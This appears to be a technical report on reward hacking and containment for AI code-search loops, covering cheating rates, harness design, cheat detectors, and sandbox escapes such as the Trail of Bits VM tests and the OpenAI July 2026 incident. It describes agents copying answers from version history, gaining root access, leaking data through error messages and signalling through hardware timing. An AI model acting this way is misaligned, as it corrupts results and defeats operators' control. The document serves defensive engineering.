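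The table compares the main results. Gabor and colleagues cite the figures for o3, which come from METR's tests on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and HCAST, a broader set of software tasks.

| Test | What counts as cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving agents, GPU tasks | Public score improves, private score does not | 73.8% |
| Self-improving agents, contest tasks | Public score improves, private score does not | 46.8% |
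| EvilGenie, clear problems | Writing in answers or altering the tests | 0.7% to 2.1% |
| EvilGenie, ambiguous problems | Writing in answers or altering the tests | 22% to 44% |
| ImpossibleBench, software repair (GPT-5) | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | 54% and 76% |
| ImpossibleBench, contest problems with one changed answer (GPT-5) | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | 2.9% |
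| METR, RE-Bench (o3) | Reward hacking, as judged by METR | 30.4% |
| METR, HCAST (o3) | Reward hacking, as judged by METR | 0.7% |

The model o3 cheated more than 40 times as often on one set of METR's tasks as on the other. The cheating rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how often the same model will cheat in a different harness.

### Answers left inside the sandbox

A program can also cheat by looking up the answer. Poolside, which builds AI models for coding, was training a model called Laguna M.1 with reinforcement learning. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, rose by about 20 percentage points to roughly 64%. That would have put it at the top of the public rankings, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped similarly, so the staff suspected reward hacking.

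*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, traces the cheating to a mistake in what was put inside the container. Each task asks for a change that a project's developers have already made. The benchmark supplied the project as it stood before the change, but the container also held the project's later version history, which included the developers' solution. The container worked as its operators had configured it, and the model found the solution in the history and copied it.

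Poolside removed the later history and worked with Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, to correct the public version. Poolside also found similar leftovers in the code or task files of three other benchmarks. Agents then looked for the solutions on GitHub, and when Poolside blocked that site, they tried package registries and web archives. The operators had allowed internet access, so these were not escapes. Many tasks need that access, and other parts of the harness used GitHub to install software.

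Some cases were hard to judge. One agent found a published program for a similar problem and used it as inspiration without copying it, which is normal practice among programmers. Adams and colleagues found that other companies' agents, including one running GPT-5.4, also searched for answers.

OpenAI found a similar pattern in its own training. Cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the July incident, and the vast majority of it involved finding answers on public websites or in version history. OpenAI discovered the increase by reviewing the models' written reasoning after the incident, so better detection during training probably does not explain it.

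In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send inputs to a hidden copy and look at the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the hidden copy was stored. It used the flaw to obtain the library's code, then submitted that code as its own. This was both an escape and a harness exploit, and it earned a reward.

Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent gained root access to its environment and changed the time directly. It achieved the required result, and training rewarded it for going outside its permitted tools. OpenAI found that this kind of probing also increased during one of the runs.

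### Do more capable models cheat more?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on their software-repair tasks. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, had one of the highest cheating rates. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Other results suggest the opposite. On SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, although none had a gap of zero. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in cheating over time across all the models they tested, but they did find a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that newer models may have stopped cheating only on problems they can now solve, and may still cheat on harder ones.

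AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed tried to cheat in some cybersecurity tests. The rate of cheating, which counts attempts as well as successes, had no clear link to capability. AISI thinks the details of a model's training affect the rate, as well as its ability. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

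*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) provides evidence that agents selected for a score can become better at research without cheating more on a new kind of task. The researchers let agents improve themselves over several generations and selected them by a numerical grade. They then tested the agents on GPU tasks not used in the selection, and the later agents cheated less often than the earlier ones. The test covered only 38 combinations of task and setting, and the researchers could not tell which changes had caused the decline.

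Much of the disagreement goes away if the rate of cheating has two parts. In a simple model that ignores cheating on tasks the agent could have solved honestly,

$$c = (1 - p)\,h$$

where $c$ is the share of tasks on which an agent cheats, $p$ is the share it can solve honestly, and $h$ is the chance that it cheats when it cannot. Suppose a new model raises $p$ from 50% to 90% and $h$ from 20% to 60%. Its overall rate of cheating falls from 10% to 6%, even though it is three times as likely to cheat when it is stuck.

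SpecBench and EvilGenie measure something close to $c$, which tends to fall as models solve more tasks honestly. ImpossibleBench sets $p$ to zero and measures $h$ directly. The studies can all be right, because better models need to cheat less often, but some of them are also more likely to cheat when they have no honest way to succeed. Training and instructions can change $h$ substantially, which would explain why the Claude models do not follow the general trend.

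A code search loop often works on problems that may have no better solution, so $p$ is close to zero for most candidates. This makes ImpossibleBench the closer comparison. Even a low rate of cheating matters in such a search. If 2.9% of candidates cheated successfully, as GPT-5 did on the contest problems, a search of 6,000 candidates would produce about 174 false results and rank them above any honest candidate with a smaller gain.

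## How can the scorer be kept out of the candidate's reach?

Many of these false scores occurred because the harness relied on something besides the candidate's answer, such as a clock or a file of solutions, that the candidate could read or change. A sound harness lets a candidate affect its score only through the output being judged. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written code that runs on accelerator chips, includes this among its four principles, requiring the evaluator to keep control of the measurement path.

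### A search for a faster sorting function

Google Cloud's API reference for AlphaEvolve uses a sorting search as its sample experiment, with a budget of 250 programs and running time as the score. Suppose an operator builds a harness for such a search. It gives each candidate a list $x$, takes back a list $y$ of length $n$, and accepts $y$ only if

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n \quad \text{and} \quad c_y(v) = c_x(v) \text{ for every value } v$$

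where $c_x(v)$ is the number of times $v$ appears in $x$, and $c_y(v)$ the number of times it appears in $y$. The first condition alone would accept GenProg's empty list, and the second rejects it. Together they define correct sorting completely, so the harness needs no stored answers. It does need its own copy of the input, because the function in Google's sample sorts in place, which overwrites the list it receives.

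In the simplest design, the harness loads the candidate with `exec` and calls it as an ordinary function. This offers little protection, because the candidate shares memory with the clock, the checker, the copy of the input and the variable that holds the score, and Python lets running code replace most of these. The candidate may also leave code running in the background after it returns.

The second design uses two processes on one machine:

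1. The harness starts the candidate under a separate user account, in a clean directory, with no access to the harness's files.
2. Once the candidate has loaded, the harness generates a list, starts its own clock and sends the list.
3. The candidate sends back its answer as plain data, and the harness stops the clock when the whole list has arrived.
4. The harness kills everything the candidate started, then checks the answer.

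The candidate can no longer alter the clock or the checker unless it escapes the sandbox. It cannot sort the list in advance, because the list does not exist until the clock is about to start. It also cannot put off the work until the clock has stopped, as some GPU programs did, because the harness waits for every number before stopping the clock.

Small departures from these steps can undo the separation. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring fault in which the scorer loads the agent's file in a format that can carry executable code, so the agent's code runs inside the scorer. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, takes the grade from the grader's own output, never from a file the agent could have changed. *MELD* (2026), a system of AI research agents, rebuilds a clean directory each time it scores one of its game-playing programs.

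Timing also becomes harder. Suppose sending the list back and forth takes 10 milliseconds, and a new candidate cuts the sorting itself from 12 milliseconds to 6. The measured time falls from 22 milliseconds to 16, so a 50% reduction looks like 27%. The harness can correct for this by timing a trusted program that returns the list unsorted, then subtracting that time. Letting the candidate time itself would be easier, but the candidate could then tamper with the clock.

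The third design puts the inputs, clock and checker on a scoring machine, while a worker machine runs the candidate. Only lists travel between them. Even if the candidate takes over the worker, the clock and checker are on the other machine. But network delays add noise to the timings. A variation of half a millisecond is about 4% of a 12-millisecond sort, so the harness has to send work in large batches. An operator could instead run the candidate in a microVM and keep the clock on the host, which reduces the noise but depends on the microVM to contain the candidate.

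*ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build biological AI tools, combines the second and third designs. The agent and the scorer run in separate pods, and the scorer's pod has no network access. The harness stops the agent's processes, then runs the submitted tool in the scorer's pod under an account that cannot read the answers. A separate trusted process computes the score. The final boundary between the tool and the answers is therefore the separation of accounts on one system, as in the two-process design.

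| Class of false score | One process | Two processes | Separate machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the clock, checker or score | Possible | Ruled out unless the candidate escapes | Ruled out, even if the candidate controls the worker |
| Reading the inputs early | Possible | Ruled out unless the candidate escapes | Ruled out |
| Finishing the work after the clock stops | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
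| Disrupting the scorer by exhausting memory or processor time | Possible | Possible without resource limits | Affects only the worker |
| Recognising predictable inputs | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Calling an existing sorting routine | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Passing an incomplete check | Possible | Possible | Possible |

To estimate how much such separation would help, Zheng and colleagues took 419 recorded exploits from 178 agent tasks and worked out which ones each of six isolation measures would have blocked. Moving the scorer to a separate environment would have protected 82 to 95% of the tasks exposed to each of four failures: seeing hidden material, altering the scorer's files or settings, slipping in undeclared files, and supplying a false score directly. Restricting system calls and privileges and blocking the network, the measures that do most to prevent escapes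 from a container, would each have removed only about 2% of the exposure.

These are estimates from past runs, and an agent blocked from one route might have tried another. None of the six measures helped when the scorer counted a crash or a missing result as a pass, or when its test did not match the task's purpose.

### AlphaEvolve's three gates

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides scoring into three stages. Validation checks for syntax errors and security violations without running the candidate's main logic. Verification runs the candidate in an isolated environment and counts how many functional tests it passes. Evaluation measures performance, such as speed, once the program is shown to be correct.

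The isolated environment is the only security boundary among these gates, and the customer decides how strong it is. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* tells customers to run evolved code "securely" and to move from a local process to a cluster as the work grows in complexity and scale. But even in a small experiment, a candidate can interfere with a scorer that runs in the same process.

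The order of the gates matters too. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so that a program passing four tests out of five scores 0.8, and suggests turning even hard requirements into penalties. This gives the search a direction to follow. But if speed can outweigh the penalty, a program that returns the list unsorted may beat every honest one. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recognises this risk and recommends a much larger penalty. A safer rule for the sorting search is

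$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} q - 1 & \text{if } q < 1 \\ \text{speedup} & \text{if } q = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the share of tests passed. Speedup is always positive, so every program that passes all the tests outranks every program that fails one, and the failing programs still get partial credit.

### Which of the other advice is a boundary?

Google Cloud also recommends several defences against reward hacking. Most are filters, which catch some bad programs but do not limit what the rest can do.

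| Advice | Kind | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reject code that uses names such as `exec`, `getattr` or `os` | Filter | Other routes to the same functions |
| Check that code outside the markers is unchanged | Filter | What the code inside the markers does when it runs |
| Run the function twice on one input and compare the outputs | Filter | Wrong answers that are the same each time |
| Treat a run that ends in microseconds as suspicious | Filter | Cheats with believable running times |
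| Keep the scoring code in a file the model cannot see | Filter | Programs that read the file when they run |
| Test winners on held-out data after the experiment | Boundary, if candidates cannot reach the data | Weaknesses that both sets of tests share |

The API reference calls the first item a "security filter" and tells customers always to use one. RestrictedPython did much more than check for forbidden names and still had six serious flaws in about three years. A list of names is therefore at best a simple first filter.

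Some systems need the second check. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, does not enforce its markers when it applies a diff, according to *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026). It is safer to score with a clean copy of the scorer that the candidate never had access to, so that the candidate's edits have no effect. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) does this in its strictest setting, which also denies the agent access to test data during training. The benchmark also tests each protection separately, because an agent that can't access the data can still tamper with an editable scorer.

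Running a function twice catches accidental randomness, but if both runs share a process, the candidate can save its first answer and return it the second time. The harness should time the first run, or use a fresh process and a fresh list for the second.

Timing checks can be more precise than a rule about microseconds. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the shortest time the hardware would allow:

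$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}}, \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

The minimum possible runtime for one large matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA H100 chip is about 0.138 milliseconds, so any faster result must be wrong. Sorting ten million eight-byte numbers requires reading and writing at least 160 MB, which takes 3.2 milliseconds at 50 GB per second. Real sorting takes much longer, so a false result could show a large speedup and still be slower than this minimum.

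### Error messages as a way out

Hiding the scoring code from the model works less well if the harness sends back detailed error messages. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an evolutionary system built on AI agents, returned full error traces in its early experiments. The traces from 120 of 131 failed evaluations revealed where the evaluator's file was stored. The researchers found no sign that any program or model had used this information.

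Two runs used error messages to get data out. In one, the model first tested whether an error message would reach it. Its program then simulated about 150 rules on data it had generated and returned the rankings in error messages. In the other, the program deliberately failed at the end of the formal evaluation and reported its internal counters. Neither revealed hidden test data, but the second shows that a program can report on what it saw during scoring.

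Google Cloud recommends including logs and failure details in later prompts to help the model correct its mistakes. The API reference suggests shortening raw error traces, but the reason it gives is to avoid triggering safety filters. An operator with hidden tests could instead return a few fixed categories, such as "wrong order" or "timed out". Some information about the tests would still leak, because each score depends on them and a long search receives thousands of scores.

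### Fixed seeds and fresh inputs

Google Cloud recommends fixing the random seed, the starting number from which a program generates apparently random values, so that the same program always gets the same score. Google's tutorial also uses five fixed test cases for its route-planning example. But a search that tests sorting programs on the same lists thousands of times can evolve one that works well only on those lists, or that simply stores the answers.

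If every candidate gets different inputs, some will get easier lists. Suppose 6,000 equally good programs have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1%. The luckiest would look nearly 4% better than average, and the search would choose it as a parent.

The harness can avoid both problems by keeping its seed secret and recording it. It draws new lists for each batch of candidates, scores the whole batch on the same lists, and rescores the current best program on them too. This makes the comparison fair, and the recorded seed lets the operator repeat it exactly later. The candidate's own seed can stay fixed, but its randomness must be separate from the harness's, as in MELD, which keeps the randomness of a game's opponent away from the candidate.

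Fresh inputs also need to be varied, because a candidate tested only on random positive numbers may fail on negative numbers or repeated values. For this reason, the Stanford group added a tool that draws test data from several distributions.

Some searches do not need fresh inputs. Google's circle-packing example has only one case to solve, fitting 26 circles into a square, so a program that just prints an excellent arrangement has done the job. A sorting function that prints a stored list, by contrast, is useless.

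### How well cheat detectors work

An operator can also look for cheating after a program has run. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues compared AI judges, which read each solution, with held-out tests. On the clear problems, the GPT-5 judge had one false positive and missed no known case of cheating, and held-out tests added little.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the comparison of judges included only 12 cases of reward hacking, and only four or five were on clear problems. The researchers also reviewed mainly programs that a detector had flagged, so they could have missed cheating that no detector caught.

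Hidden tests may be more useful for running a search than for studying cheating. Across the three coding agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. A researcher counting cheats would call the last four false alarms, but someone running a search would want to reject them too. On the clear problems, no program with hard-coded answers passed all the hidden tests. Three heuristic programs did, because the hidden tests came from the same poorly chosen set as the visible ones.

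Larger tests of AI judges give weaker results. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four models as judges on 1,577 coding examples, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5%. They caught between 67% and 87% of reward hacks, and the best judge had a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. If 60 of 6,000 candidate programs were reward hacks, that judge would catch about 52 of them and wrongly flag about 280 legitimate programs. The eight it missed could still rank at the top.

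*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) partly attributes the misses to judges' tendency to treat degenerate solutions as poor engineering. NIST found that its AI reviewers became much more reliable when they had the intended solution to compare with, but a search for a new algorithm usually has no such solution to give them.

Better records also help. Zheng and colleagues' system, which uses evidence from the evaluation infrastructure, was right in 96% of the cases it judged, but it gave no verdict in about an eighth of all cases. A model that saw only the agent's transcript and the result was right in 36%. The researchers chose tasks that needed evidence from the run itself, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

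A search process can also exploit a judge whose verdict affects the score. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited. Using a judge to choose programs for human review is therefore safer than using it to award points.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

In the cache study, researchers evolved rules for deciding which stored data a language model should discard to save memory. One program returned every item instead of selecting a few, but still received a high score because the evaluator did not check how many items it returned. Running the program on another machine would have produced the same score. The researchers added the missing check. When another program exploited the same kind of gap, they discarded that program and reported an earlier one.

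*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematical study that used AlphaEvolve, found that some apparently perfect scores came from weak tests or faulty scoring. It argues that an evolved function can be interpreted only together with the tests, inputs and penalties that shaped it.

A program can produce the correct output in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent did the analysis, another downloaded the answers from a public website, and both got full marks. Similarly, a sorted list does not show whether a candidate used a new algorithm or called a library. Calling a library may be fine if the operator only wants fast code, but if the goal is a new algorithm, the harness has to withhold the library or someone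 has to read the winning program.

### When a proof can replace tests

Unlike tests, which cover only some inputs, a proof can cover all of them. A candidate could supply a sorting function with a proof that its output meets both conditions of the sorting check for every input. A proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, would then accept or reject the proof. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) considers acceptance by a reliable checker strong grounds for belief, but notes that this works only in fields that have such a checker.

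The operator has to write the statement to be proved. If the statement required only that the output be sorted, a program that always returned an empty list could have a valid proof. The proof also has to apply to the code that will run, so it must cover any translation by a compiler. Wasmtime's developers had this problem when their formal model fell behind the compiler it described.

The checker's settings also have to stay out of the candidate's reach. Zheng and colleagues report a task in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, in which an agent's submission switched off part of the checking. The scorer ran in isolation and rebuilt the project from scratch, but it used the submitted setting and gave an invalid proof full marks. An operator can guard against this by rechecking the finished proof with a separate checker whose settings the submission cannot change.

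Many mathematical searches only require checking the object that the program finds, without proving anything about the program itself. When a condition must hold at infinitely many points, approximate checks can leave a gap, which AlphaEvolve has exploited. A proof covering every point would close it. A search for fast sorting programs would still need a clock outside the candidate's reach, because a proof of correctness does not measure speed.

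## What containment does a code search loop need?

Keeping the scorer out of reach protects the results, but the operator also needs reason to believe that the sandbox will hold for the whole run. Assurance is justified confidence that a boundary will hold against a specific adversary. The adversary matters because the same container may confine randomly mutated code for years but fail within hours against an agent that knows the latest kernel flaws.

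The aviation and nuclear power industries traditionally write such arguments down as safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI treats them as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of those industries.

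### How much a clean test record shows

The obvious evidence is a test in which nothing escapes. Suppose each candidate has the same small chance $p$ of escaping, independently of the others. The chance of at least one escape among $n$ candidates is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, $P$ is about 9.5% for 100,000 candidates, the most that Google's service allows in one experiment. For a million candidates it is about 63%.

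An operator doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate it. Suppose 3,000 test candidates run and none escapes. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

$$(1 - p)^{3000} = 0.05$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.1%. The true value could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. At 0.1%, a search of 100,000 candidates would still produce about 100 escapes.

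| Tests with no escape | 95% upper bound on $p$ | Chance of an escape in 100,000 candidates at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Almost certain |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 63% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1% |

To bring the risk down to 1% by testing alone, the operator would have to run about 300 times as many tests as the search has candidates. The tests would also have to resemble the real candidates, which is doubtful because the search's output changes as it runs and the operator may switch to a stronger model halfway.

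Tests can expose a weak boundary, but passing them doesn't prove the boundary is strong, so confidence also has to come from how the boundary works. For example, a candidate program with no network connection can't send data out, however many candidates the search tries, unless one of them first breaks some other boundary.

### Why candidates do not fail independently

The formula also assumes that no candidate benefits from what an earlier one did. Suppose an escape takes two steps, and each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of managing each step. A candidate that has to do both itself has a 1 in 100 million chance of escaping, so a search of 100,000 candidates has a 0.1% chance of an escape.

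Suppose the first step leaves something behind, such as a changed file or code that later programs inherit. Every later candidate then needs only the second step, and the chance of an escape rises above 99.9%. Even if only one later candidate in 100 can use what the first step left, the chance is about 9%.

A search loop passes code on by design, and shared storage can have the same effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from July 2026, when agents on separate tests pooled their discoveries through a package service.

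Dependence between escapes does not always make a first escape more likely. If all the escapes come from one flaw that either exists or doesn't, they will cluster, so many runs will have none, but a run that has one may go on to have thousands.

Layers of defence can also fail together. Suppose two boundaries each fail against one candidate in 1,000. If the failures are independent, one candidate in a million gets past both. If a single flaw defeats both boundaries for one candidate in 10,000, about 100 times as many get through. The OpenAI technical report on the incident also concludes that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls.

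### Requirements for four kinds of loop

No established standard grades code search loops by how they produce candidates. The grading below is inferred from recorded flaws, benchmarks and incidents, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Requirement | Random mutation of small programs | Language model without tools | Agents with a shell | Many agents with strong hacking skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
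| Isolation | WebAssembly, or a container with a strict system-call filter | WebAssembly for numerical functions, otherwise gVisor or a microVM | A microVM for each agent | MicroVMs on dedicated machines, with separate barriers around those machines |
| Egress | None | None for candidates; only the controller reaches the model | The model service only, with packages downloaded in advance | None, including through shared services; a read-only cached copy of what the task needs |
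| Credentials | None | None where the candidate runs | Held by a proxy outside the microVM | None that work anywhere else, and new ones for each run |
| Shared state | A clean directory for each candidate | Clean memory and disk for each candidate, and limited error messages | Nothing writable in common between tasks | The same, plus checks for hidden signals |
| Resource limits | Processor, memory, disk, processes and an outside clock | The same | The same, plus a token budget and a permitted way to give up | The same, with tighter budgets for tasks nobody has solved |
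| Monitoring | Crash counts and inspection of winners | The same, plus a log of refused system calls | Live review of actions, with records the agent can't alter | Several independent monitors and staff on call |
| Shutdown | Kill the candidate at its deadline | Stop the search and quarantine the program's descendants | Cut off the model and the network automatically | Halt every agent automatically, and test the halt regularly |

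When a search loop writes code by random mutation, harmful programs arise by accident and persist if selection favors them. Such a loop is unlikely to find a sandbox escape that takes several exact steps. It is much more likely to produce code that deletes files, fills a disk or runs past its deadline. Resource limits and a clean directory are simple ways to handle most of these problems.

A language model without tools can still use published flaws to write a whole attack into one candidate program. It gets little information back, so a complicated attack is hard. But a short program can exploit some kernel flaws, such as Copy Fail, so an ordinary container is a poor choice even when the model has no shell. The model's login belongs with the controller, outside the sandbox. If candidates can call a language model, they can react to what they find, and the loop needs the stricter measures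 for agents.

Agents with a shell can explore and retry. Operators often try to restrain them with denylists, which are lists of forbidden commands. Rashidi's survey describes a test of 1,709 denylists published on GitHub, of which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. It also describes a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. An agent with a shell therefore needs containment as well as a denylist.

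Agents' credentials should also expire. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that issues permissions for one part of a task and withdraws them when that part ends. Agents also need a permitted way to give up, because OpenAI names difficult tasks without a safe exit as one driver of the July incident. An agent that can report "no improvement found" without penalty has less reason to look for one outside the task's limits.

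### When the agents are skilled attackers

The best public evidence on agents with strong hacking skills comes from a Trail of Bits test on an ordinary virtual machine. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) reports that the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, first used a flaw in the host's kernel, CVE-2026-53359, that had become public a few weeks earlier. The attack froze the host instead of finishing cleanly, but Dinaburg counts it as an escape and has no doubt that a revised version would have worked.

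After Dinaburg updated the kernel, the agent escaped through libslirp, a networking library. It used a known flaw, CVE-2026-9539, that Debian 12 had not patched, and a bug that had a fix but no CVE number. Dinaburg then built the virtual machine software from its latest source code. Over roughly 12 hours, the agent found three zero-days and combined them with a kernel bug. The fix for that bug had not reached Debian because nobody had recognised the bug as a security issue.

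Installing updates promptly would have stopped only the first of these attacks. Dinaburg advises treating such agents as an advanced persistent threat, a term for skilled attackers who keep working on one target for a long time. An operator should plan for the microVM to fail and decide in advance what an escaped agent would find outside it.

### What open-source search tools provide

The defaults of two open-source tools fall well short of these requirements. OpenEvolve recommends an ordinary Python installation and offers Docker as an option. In its quick-start example, the user stores the language model's API key in an environment variable and then runs OpenEvolve on their own machine. Programs started from that session normally inherit the variable, so a candidate program may be able to read the key unless the evaluator removes it.

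OpenEvolve's Docker example runs the whole search in one container and gives it write access to the user's current directory. The command sets no memory limit and leaves the network on, which the controller needs to reach the model. The container therefore gives the host some protection but puts no boundary between the candidate and the evaluator. The "component isolation" OpenEvolve advertises is a reproducibility feature. Users write their own evaluators and can add a sandbox there, but OpenEvolve does not add one itself.

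HyperAgents, a research prototype from Meta, needs stronger containment because its agents rewrite their own code from one generation to the next. It starts a new Docker container for each generation and removes it afterwards, so leftover files can't affect later runs. Its documentation warns that this setup is "not a complete security boundary" and that code in the container can still make network requests.

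HyperAgents leaves memory and processor limits to the user. It recommends using a dedicated machine without sensitive data, having a person read each generation's changes, and running at most five generations for a new experiment. This is sensible for a trial, but few people would keep reading the changes through a long search.

According to the documentation, users should also keep login keys in a particular file and exclude it from version control. But HyperAgents copies the entire project folder into the container. Docker does not apply version control exclusions, so it copies the keys too unless the user separately excludes the file from Docker's copy.

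### Testing the scoring environment

An operator can check many of these settings automatically. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 small Python tests that run in the environment where a harness normally scores candidates. Each test tries one action and records whether the environment allowed it.

| What the tests try to do | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Read details of the system, its directories and its files | 19 |
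| Change files, their contents or their permissions | 17 |
| Contact the outside world | 8 |
| Exhaust resources, gain root access or shut the system down | 7 |

Rabin and colleagues ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source system for assessing AI models. The results largely confirmed that the configuration worked as intended, but they also showed that the container exposed environment variables that needed investigation, so the team reviewed its container settings. The operator has to decide what each result means, because some of the tests should succeed even in a working sandbox. For example, a candidate may legitimately need to know the time zone.

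The suite is mainly useful for catching misconfiguration. Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges, and they have seen researchers run generated code on personal laptops with few or no protections. Running a quick set of checks after every settings change would catch much of this.

A clean result is much weaker evidence that the sandbox would contain a skilled attacker. The suite does not search for new flaws in the kernel. Its network tests mostly try to reach outside services directly. The agents in the environment OpenAI used in July got out through a service they had permission to use, so that environment might well have passed these tests. The suite also does not check whether a candidate can alter its own score or leave something behind for the next candidate. Operators would have to add tests for the services and files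 in their own harness.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI's controls are the most fully described example of containment for agents with strong hacking skills. By late August 2026, OpenAI required high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It had one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set across the surrounding cluster. It barred high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and set out to isolate, restrict or replace the services that work could still reach.

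OpenAI was still developing tools to test its environments regularly with its own models, and a company-wide way to halt tests. Its new monitoring of models' reasoning was meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Agents could therefore keep running for about an hour after the monitoring found a problem.

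*OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 September a model in a training run reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS server, which translates web names into addresses. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. An automatic shutdown provides little assurance unless it has been tested under realistic conditions. SandboxEval includes a DNS query among its tests, and a similar check might have revealed the misconfiguration earlier.

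OpenAI paused its top training work for 11 days. It then moved all training of its most advanced models offline, where the models search a cached copy of the web. Constantin reports that OpenAI cannot yet cut these environments off completely, because some tests depend on outside connections and staff need those connections to monitor the models.

OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack the new defences, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents chained flaws together to escape microVMs. Others sent signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware, which let tasks communicate without sharing files. Constantin gives no severity scores for the flaws. OpenAI sent fixes to the projects behind Kata Containers, gVisor, Docker and the Linux kernel, and added monitoring for the hidden signals.

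The agents found no easy way to escape the sandbox undetected by OpenAI's monitors. This is better evidence than a count of ordinary runs, because they were trying to escape and could build on one another's work. But the test covers only what those models could find, and OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws it does not know about.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents sandboxing as the main safeguard during research, with alignment tests and close monitoring before wider use inside the company. Under this policy, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so the full delay also includes the time taken to detect the problem.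 If detection took 15 minutes, as in September, the full delay would be about 16 minutes.

Other organisations have also tightened their controls. Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own incident and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. By then it had tightened internet access, started to monitor tests in real time and reassessed their design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

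Few operators could afford to repeat OpenAI's tests. A small group that wants to run many skilled agents can more simply use a downloaded model on a machine physically disconnected from any network. This rules out most of the strongest models, because they are available only as online services.

### What a formal proof would add

Unlike testing, formal verification covers every input. If a proof rules out a class of flaw, $p$ is zero for that class as long as the proof's assumptions hold, no matter how many candidates run or how they cooperate.

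The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Researchers proved that its code does what its specification requires, and later that the kernel keeps programs apart as configured. It has roughly 10,000 lines of C, and verifying it took 20 person-years. At the same effort per line, Linux would take about 80,000 person-years.

AI is quickly reducing the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to patch bugs it had found. An operator does not need to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a separate checker verifies every step. Somebody still has to read the statement that was proved and decide whether it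 covers what the operator needs.

Such a statement often covers a limited property, for example that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This leaves out larger inputs and other kinds of error. Combining hundreds of these results into a proof about a whole sandbox would be a much larger project.

Even a fully verified sandbox would leave gaps. The main seL4 proofs assume that the processor behaves as specified, and they do not cover timing, which OpenAI's agents used to signal between machines. seL4 can also run virtual machines, but the kernel's proof does not cover the software that imitates their devices.

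Most of the recent incidents had causes outside the kernel, such as a shared login, a package service with internet access and a misconfigured DNS server, so a proof about the kernel would not have prevented them. A proof about the network configuration could have helped with some of them, but only if it had covered every service that could pass on a request. For now, proofs are most useful for small components that many loops rely on, such as a WebAssembly compiler or a microVM's virtual devices.

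### Whether engineering is enough

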